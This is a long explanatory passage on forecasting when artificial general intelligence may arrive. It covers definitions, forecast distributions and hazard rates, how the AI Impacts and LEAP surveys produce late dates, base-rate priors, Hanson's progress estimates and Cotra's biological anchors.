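# How to reason strategically when AGI may be decades or centuries away

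## What is an AGI timeline, and what counts as a long one?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they must be ready. In 2026, serious forecasts range from the next year to the next century, partly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they use "AGI" for different events or reduce a wide range of dates to a single year.

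### Which event the forecast is about

Some people think AGI is already here. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions it in *Broad Timelines*, an essay he wrote that spring for the research organisation Forethought. He would set the bar higher, but he finds the matter debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that they will walk into it and should pack for it, but they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it.

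To forecast a date for AGI, forecasters still have to choose a definition. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition with commercial conditions. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system that outperformed every expert but ran only in a laboratory, at ten times a worker's wage, would meet the AI Futures Project's definition but not the panel's.

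Neither definition requires a machine that can do physical work, such as laying pipe. Tests that include physical work can push the date further out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, illustrates why in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, by asking what would happen to a sector if all the humans left it. Farm output would fall to zero, because tractors do not drive themselves to the field, repair themselves and decide what to plant. In her terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could first keep it running, if poorly, without people, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

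Cotra then applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects production to reach them later because it requires mining, electrical engineering and a great many robots.

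People disagree about how long afterwards. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come. They agree on the test, so a more precise definition wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND. Ord defines it as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable.

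The effects of an AI capability can come long after the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products with it are widely used; and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may move faster, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

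Cotra reckons that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time to their median date, the date by which they give even odds of its arrival. In longer forecasts, the gap in years can be far bigger. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events sound nearly the same, since a job is a bundle of tasks. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from anything the researchers know about AI.

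### Reading a timeline as a distribution

A full timeline is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% of their belief among the possible arrival dates, giving more to those that seem likelier, and may reserve some for "never". People then quote a single year from it, which leaves out most of this information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts with the AI Futures Project, is a good example because he is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. In spring 2026, Ord reported Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI would be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The distribution rose quickly and fell slowly, so most of the probability was on later years, and the median was 2030.

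The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Although he is known for expecting AGI very soon, he also gave a 10% chance that it was more than about twenty-five years away. The long tail is this small probability on dates far beyond the median. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

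Kokotajlo has since replaced these numbers. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, moved the likely automation of AI research to 2027. The older distribution is still useful for its shape, which Ord finds in nearly every careful forecast he looks at, whether it predicts AGI early or late.

Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can exaggerate how much the forecast has changed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of superhuman AI, in the single year they then thought most likely. Their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030, and some press reports compared it with the old mode of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the articles that made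 this and similar errors. If 2027 and 2028 stand for their midpoints, the mistake makes a delay of about two and a half years look like one of about three and a half.

A forecast may also carry a condition that readers miss. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It does not predict that no government will act, and if governments slowed the work and AGI came in 2045, that would not show the forecast to be wrong.

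Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. So someone can take a very distant AGI seriously without thinking it likely. Ord gives slightly better than even odds that transformative AI arrives before 2040, but he still sees a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

### Hazard rates

The same beliefs can take another form. The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, provided that it has not arrived already. Suppose the rate is 2% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is then 98%, and the chance of getting through ten such years is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of AGI within ten years. In general, for a yearly rate *h* and a span of *n* years:

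chance of arrival within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The 2% annual rate gives about a 64% chance of AGI within fifty years and 87% within a century. The median is about 34 years away, or around 2061 counting from the end of 2026, and the 80% interval runs from about five years to 114. The mode, or single most likely year, is the first, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived in any earlier one. One person could therefore accurately report this forecast as "most likely next year" and another as "probably not before 2060".

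If the chance of AGI is the same every year, then after ten years without AGI the median is still 34 years away. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that steady. Kokotajlo's spring figures imply a chance of roughly 11% a year for the rest of the current presidential term. If AGI has not arrived by the start of each later term, the chance is about 15% a year in the next term and about 10% a year in the one after. The rise is consistent with expecting current methods to produce AGI soon. The rate then falls, presumably because a long stretch without success would suggest that those methods lack something important.

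### How the word "long" changed

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (April 2025). She recalls that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. This was a bold claim then. A 2016 post defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 ran to 8,500 words.

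People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign that such systems would arrive in the next thirty years or, in Ord's retelling, perhaps even this century. They concluded that people should work on the harm simpler systems were already doing, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions, rather than on AGI.

By 2025 many sceptics were predicting AGI in ten or twenty years, which had been the alarming view not long before. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found much the same range in the AI industry in July 2026, from superintelligence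 in 2028 to a wait of 15 to 25 years.

Individual forecasters changed their estimates just as much. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by November 2020.

It is less clear that the whole world has moved with them. A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short only "within people the author knows about in tech circles", and described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. That anecdote is weak evidence, but the objection has some support in surveys, which still include dates beyond 2100, such as the 2116 median.

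At the end of 2026, a workable definition of a long timeline is that its median is at least twenty years away, in 2046 or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median of 2050, so its timeline is long. Erdil's median of 2045 is a year too early. Ord's timeline has a long tail, but its median is before 2046, so it is not long by this definition.

Anyone who holds a long timeline in December 2026 has more to explain than in 2020. Wiblin reports that AI systems often finish well-specified software tasks that would take a professional a full day. Several systems scored full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by that summer AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions with machine-checked proofs. AI systems were much worse at messy work. When one managed a café in Stockholm, the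 café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in the two months after it opened.

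## How do expert surveys produce dates decades or centuries away?

Survey organisers calculate dates such as 2116 for the full automation of labour from questionnaire answers, and no respondent has to give such a date. The organisers collect a few probabilities from each person, fit a curve to them, average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Some of their choices in this process change the result by decades, while others hardly affect it.

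### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, from autumn 2023, produced the much-quoted dates of 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people answered. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

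Some respondents answered a question about tasks, and others answered one about occupations. The tasks question, which drew 1,714 answers, was about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations question, which drew 774, was about full automation of labour, the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents were to estimate when machines could do the work, whether or not employers had bought them.

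Each question also came in two wordings. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years wording, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for occupations). If people had settled beliefs about the date, both wordings would trace out the same curve. The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out before any processing, show that they did not:

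| Median answer | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest span |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Researchers who were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks gave a median answer of 20 years. Others were asked how likely this was within a given number of years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap was similar after curve-fitting and averaging, with a 50% chance at 17 years under the first wording and 34 under the second. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier surveys and do not know which wording gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally. The 2047 date, 24 years after the survey, is a compromise between the answers that two similar groups gave to differently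 worded questions.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three points leave most years blank. To fill them in, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density at *t* years after the survey is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. It allows no arrival before the survey date and has a long tail to the right, which suits a forecast of this kind. For each respondent, a computer chose the *k* and *θ* that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

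A curve with only two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not through three. Some of the fitted curves were far from the respondents' answers. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in five thousand.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. He also tried several other standard families and a different measure of fit. The combined forecast hardly changed. The gamma curves misrepresent some individuals' beliefs, but they aren't why the survey's dates are late.

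### Averaging the curves

The averaging matters much more. For each future year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves:

average chance by year *t* = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35%, although two of the three think AGI by then is very unlikely. The median is 10%, and it would stay at 10% if the third researcher's answer fell from 90% to 11%.

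When respondents' probabilities are averaged, a confident minority pulls the early part of the forecast forward, and a doubtful minority pushes the late part back. The 2023 forecast therefore gives a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. When Adamczewski extends the same method to occupations, the average does not reach 80% until 2843. Averaging the years instead would be worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation would reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

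For occupations, the average also hides a split. By 2080 and 2100, the individual curves fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average crosses 50% around 2116, a date that describes neither cluster well.

### Why tasks gave 2047 and occupations gave 2116

If a job is a bundle of tasks, the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date, or at least close to it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, so the 69-year gap is not peculiar to one sample.

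Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the occupations question produced later dates than the tasks question, but they suggest several possible reasons. People who got the occupations question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case may well have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the delay could reflect the possibility of wars or other disasters. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.

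Or people may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing their staff. This is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly ruled out deployment.

It is unclear which date deserves more weight. The occupations question made people think about particular jobs before they answered, which could have made their answers either more careful or more pessimistic. The earlier date, from the tasks question, is reported more often. Adamczewski looked at twenty works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both.

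His own remedy is to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question, pool the answers with equal weight, and take the median of the curves:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

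His recalculation for occupations gives 2110, where the original paper has 2116. One objection to the pooled date of 2073 is that it doesn't correspond to any question the researchers were asked. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings, which disagree by a factor of two, so anyone who rejects pooling should reject it there too. He is much less sure about using the median, and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than any single year. Even that range doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

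The tasks date hardly moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these were already within a decade, so they had less room to move. Still, researchers don't seem to have reached their date for human-level AI by adding up the steps toward it.

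AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One of its dates already looks far too late. The median estimate for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. The researchers answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, so even the newest AI Impacts survey records what the field believed two years ago.

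### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and regularly sends its members new questions. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to the institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

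In the eighth LEAP round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means the commercial system whose definition limits running costs and excludes physical work. The experts were also asked in what year the panel would reach that majority, if it does so before 2100. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

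It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts left a 20% chance that it does not. To get the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies the two parts:

chance by year *t* = chance before 2100 × chance by year *t*, if before 2100

For 2050, this gives an overall chance of 80% × 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% that the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, the overall median falls around 2057, about seven years later than the panel's best-known number.

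The answer is approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate lists of answers, and the product of two medians may not equal the median of the products. For example, the first of three panellists might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second might say 80% and 20%, and the third 100% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 80%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median would give a better figure.

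Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 assuming it arrives this century. Their overall chance therefore reaches 40% in 2047, about three years before the experts' does. Specialist knowledge of AI made little difference to the date, at least on this question.

The LEAP panel's overall median is around 2057, which looks oddly late compared with the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for machines that do every task. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, and the panellists had seen more than two further years of fast progress. But different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so we can learn little from comparing their medians, and the gap doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical.

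### Asking what the panel will agree on

Part of the difference may arise because LEAP relies on a future vote of its panel to decide whether AGI has arrived, and that vote can come well after the event. Some people think AGI is already here in 2026 and many disagree, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 could sensibly expect a majority to accept it only in 2045. The panel could also declare AGI too early, and few of today's members will be around to vote in the 2090s.

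The institute asks about a vote because AGI has no agreed test, and nobody could score the forecasts without some way to settle the question. The vote provides an outcome, which also lets the institute reward accurate forecasters. But each answer then mixes a belief about AI with a belief about what other experts will say.

In its first report, the institute itself confused vote shares with probabilities. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match when the time came. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But one panellist might be certain that opinion will split and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance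 that nobody does, which makes zero the most likely vote share.

Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results. According to the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question asks directly for a probability, so this error does not affect the 80%.

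A second complaint about the same question was that even its "slow" scenario was ambitious. AI in that scenario could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that respondents who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but a scale that starts high may still affect what people regard as normal progress.

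### What the surveys measure well and badly

Survey forecasts depend partly on who answers. *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the AI Impacts method, reports that 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023 responded, even with payments of $50. Grace argues that this rate is normal for a survey of its size and that the people who replied were not mainly those worried about AI. The clearest bias she found on dates makes the forecast too late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

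Who is invited probably matters more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of that divide, but a larger survey suggests that it can be wide. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see more of the technology than almost anyone, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and the survey cannot separate the two influences.

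Respondents also probably spend little time on dates, since the AI Impacts questionnaire takes about fifteen minutes and covers far more than that. In one section, researchers estimated how much slower AI progress would have been with half the computing power, funding or data. So many answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. Someone who spends a minute or two estimating when all human work will be automated is probably reporting an impression, which would help to explain why a change of wording can double the answer. Grace herself calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because governments already rely on somebody's guess when they decide how to treat AI.

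The surveys are better at showing what a field believes. The 2023 answers show that AI researchers disagree about the date and that some expect human-level AI within twenty years. Surveys can also detect changes of mind, most reliably when the same people answer the same question twice. LEAP did this with 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Differences in respondents or wording cannot explain these small changes.

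## How do base rates and computing-power models produce long forecasts?

Forecasters can calculate a date for AGI instead of asking experts for one. They can base it on how long comparable projects took, how far research has come, or how much computing power AGI might need. Some of these calculations have put AGI a century or more away. The calculations still depend on guesses, but the forecaster has to write each one down, so other people can change a guess and see how far the date moves.

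### Counting the years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, usually considered the start of AI research. The only news about AI that this person gets each year is how many people are working on it, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably give to AGI arriving by a given year. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

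Davidson treats each year of research as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The best-known rule for this situation, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After 64 failures, one for each year from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast, so he kept the structure of the rule and lowered the starting chance.

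Call the chance of success in the first year 1/(1 + *b*). It is as if, before the work began, there had already been one success and *b* failures. Each real failure adds one to the failures, so after *n* failed years the chance of failing again in the next year is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). The chance of failing for *m* more years in a row is a product:

(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

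Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. Therefore:

chance of AGI within *m* more years = 1 − (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Davidson's central estimate for the first year is 1 in 300, so *b* is 299. Seventy years had passed without AGI by the end of 2026, and 74 remain until the end of 2100. The chance of AGI by then is 1 − 369/443, or about 17%.

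The median under this rule is even later. The chance reaches 50% when *m* equals *b* + *n*, which is now 369 years, so the median year is 2395. If 2027 also passes without AGI, the median wait grows to 370 years and the median year becomes 2397.

The result depends mostly on the first-year chance of 1 in 300. With 1 in 100, the formula gives about a 30% chance of AGI by 2100, and with 1 in 1,000 it gives about 6%. Davidson got 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other kinds of project, though he considers all of these arguments weak. He listed eleven cases in which a scientific field achieved an ambitious goal, and the median time was 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. He also looked at technologies that transformed work and society, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130, and at famous mathematical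 conjectures, which mathematicians had been solving at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

The starting year matters much less. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's estimate for 2036 was 4.2% if he counted from 1956 and 4.8% if he counted from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

Counting calendar years has an obvious drawback, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also tried counting each percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as an attempt. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many more attempts. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. His final forecast combines the three, with some weight on AGI being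 impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting year | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
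| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition.

The main objection is that the method ignores visible progress. A year in which AI systems get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing improves. Davidson acknowledges this, and says some people would consider the missing information "the most important evidence we have". In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026, leaving it out more likely makes them too low.

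So 17% by 2100 is a poor final answer for anyone who has followed AI since 2021. The calculation is more useful for answering the argument that AGI must be far off because seventy years of research haven't produced it. In the calculation, those failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would need another reason, such as having expected from the start that it would take many centuries.

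### Why doubt about the hazard rate makes a long tail

Davidson assumes that the true yearly chance of AGI never changes, but the estimated chance falls with every failure because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. The estimate falls more when a forecaster is undecided between very different possibilities.

Suppose someone gives even odds to two hazard rates. Either AGI is fairly easy and has a 10% chance of arriving each year, or it is hard and has a 0.5% chance. The average is 5.25%. Now suppose that twenty years pass without AGI. There was only a 12% chance of this if AGI was easy (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times), but a 90% chance if it was hard. The forecaster should therefore lower their belief in the easy case from 50% to 12/(12 + 90), or about 12%. The expected hazard rate is now:

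12% × 10% + 88% × 0.5% ≈ 1.6%

(It is about 1.7% if the two rates apply continuously rather than once a year.)

A second forecaster might be certain from the start that the rate is 5.25%. The two agree about the first year, but they disagree more and more about later ones:

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 5.25% a year | 2 years | 13 years | 43 years |
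| Even odds on 10% and 0.5% a year | 2 years | 22 years | 321 years |

After twenty years without AGI, the certain forecaster's median is still 13 years away, while the unsure forecaster's has moved from 22 years away to 113.

Someone can therefore have a tail of several centuries without predicting that AI progress will slow down, if they give enough probability to AGI being much harder than it looks. The length of the tail depends heavily on that probability. If the unsure forecaster put 10% on the hard case instead of 50%, their 90% date would be about 38 years away instead of 321.

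Ajeya Cotra's forecast in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) has a tail of this kind. She gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and explained in a footnote that the probability would then rise very slowly to 75%. If the models that led her to expect it soon turned out to be wrong, she would go back to "simple priors", meaning estimates that do not depend on a detailed theory of how AI develops.

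### Estimating the distance already covered

Unlike Davidson's method, an older one uses visible progress. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, returned to an AI conference almost twenty years later. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in those twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. If twenty years covers 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 years, which leaves 180. At 5%, it takes 400 years, which leaves 380.

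Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to other experienced researchers. Melanie Mitchell said that work on analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way in twenty years, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. A specialist in robotic grasping said less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that machines had passed human level in constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it at the start of the period, because they might otherwise have redefined it around whatever had since worked, which would have made progress look faster.

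Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extrapolated the answers of his roughly fifteen experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. But the same calculation on 107 answers to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave only 36 years. Hanson suggested this was because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. Experience does seem to explain part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, the answers of respondents with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, though there were only eight of them, while the answers of those with less than ten years' experience gave 24 years.

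A steady rate was a doubtful assumption even then. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. AI Impacts could record views on this question for nine people in Hanson's sample, and four of them said the same.

Straight-line extrapolation has a deeper problem when the inputs grow exponentially. An investment of £1 that doubles every year is worth £1,024 after ten years, about 0.1% of the way to a million. At 0.1% a decade, reaching a million would take almost another 10,000 years, but it takes only another ten. Inputs to AI research have also grown exponentially. If the computing power available to researchers grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it will grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ over the next 372 years. Hanson's calculation therefore assumes either that human-level AI needs an enormous amount of computing power, or that computing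 power makes little difference to progress.

The 372-year figure is hard to make sense of even if researchers' sense of the distance already allows for this. They may have meant that each doubling of computing power moves them forward by the same small step. But nobody can keep multiplying computing power at that rate for centuries, so the steps would soon have come more slowly or stopped.

Estimates of how much progress has been made towards AGI also depend on knowing how large the whole task is. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* compares AGI with self-driving cars and curing cancer, where people learned the size of the task only by completing parts of it. As AI systems learned to recognise images, write essays and pass the bar exam, people's idea of human-level AI grew to include more. This can make a field seem no closer to its goal even while it advances quickly. The expanding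 goal can also mean that an early guess of "10% of the way" was too optimistic, so it doesn't clearly favour short or long timelines.

### Comparing AI with the brain

Cotra's biological anchors report, a 2020 draft for Open Philanthropy, started from the growth in computing power. Cotra forecast when a developer could afford enough computing to train a single AI model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. To do this, she estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then how quickly the amount a developer could afford would grow.

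Nobody knew how much computing a transformative model needed, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. The difficulty was deciding what counts as training a brain. It could be one person's childhood and early adulthood, or it could be the whole of animal evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her answers, which she gave in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

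| What the training is like | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
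| All the nervous-system activity in evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggest | – | 10% |

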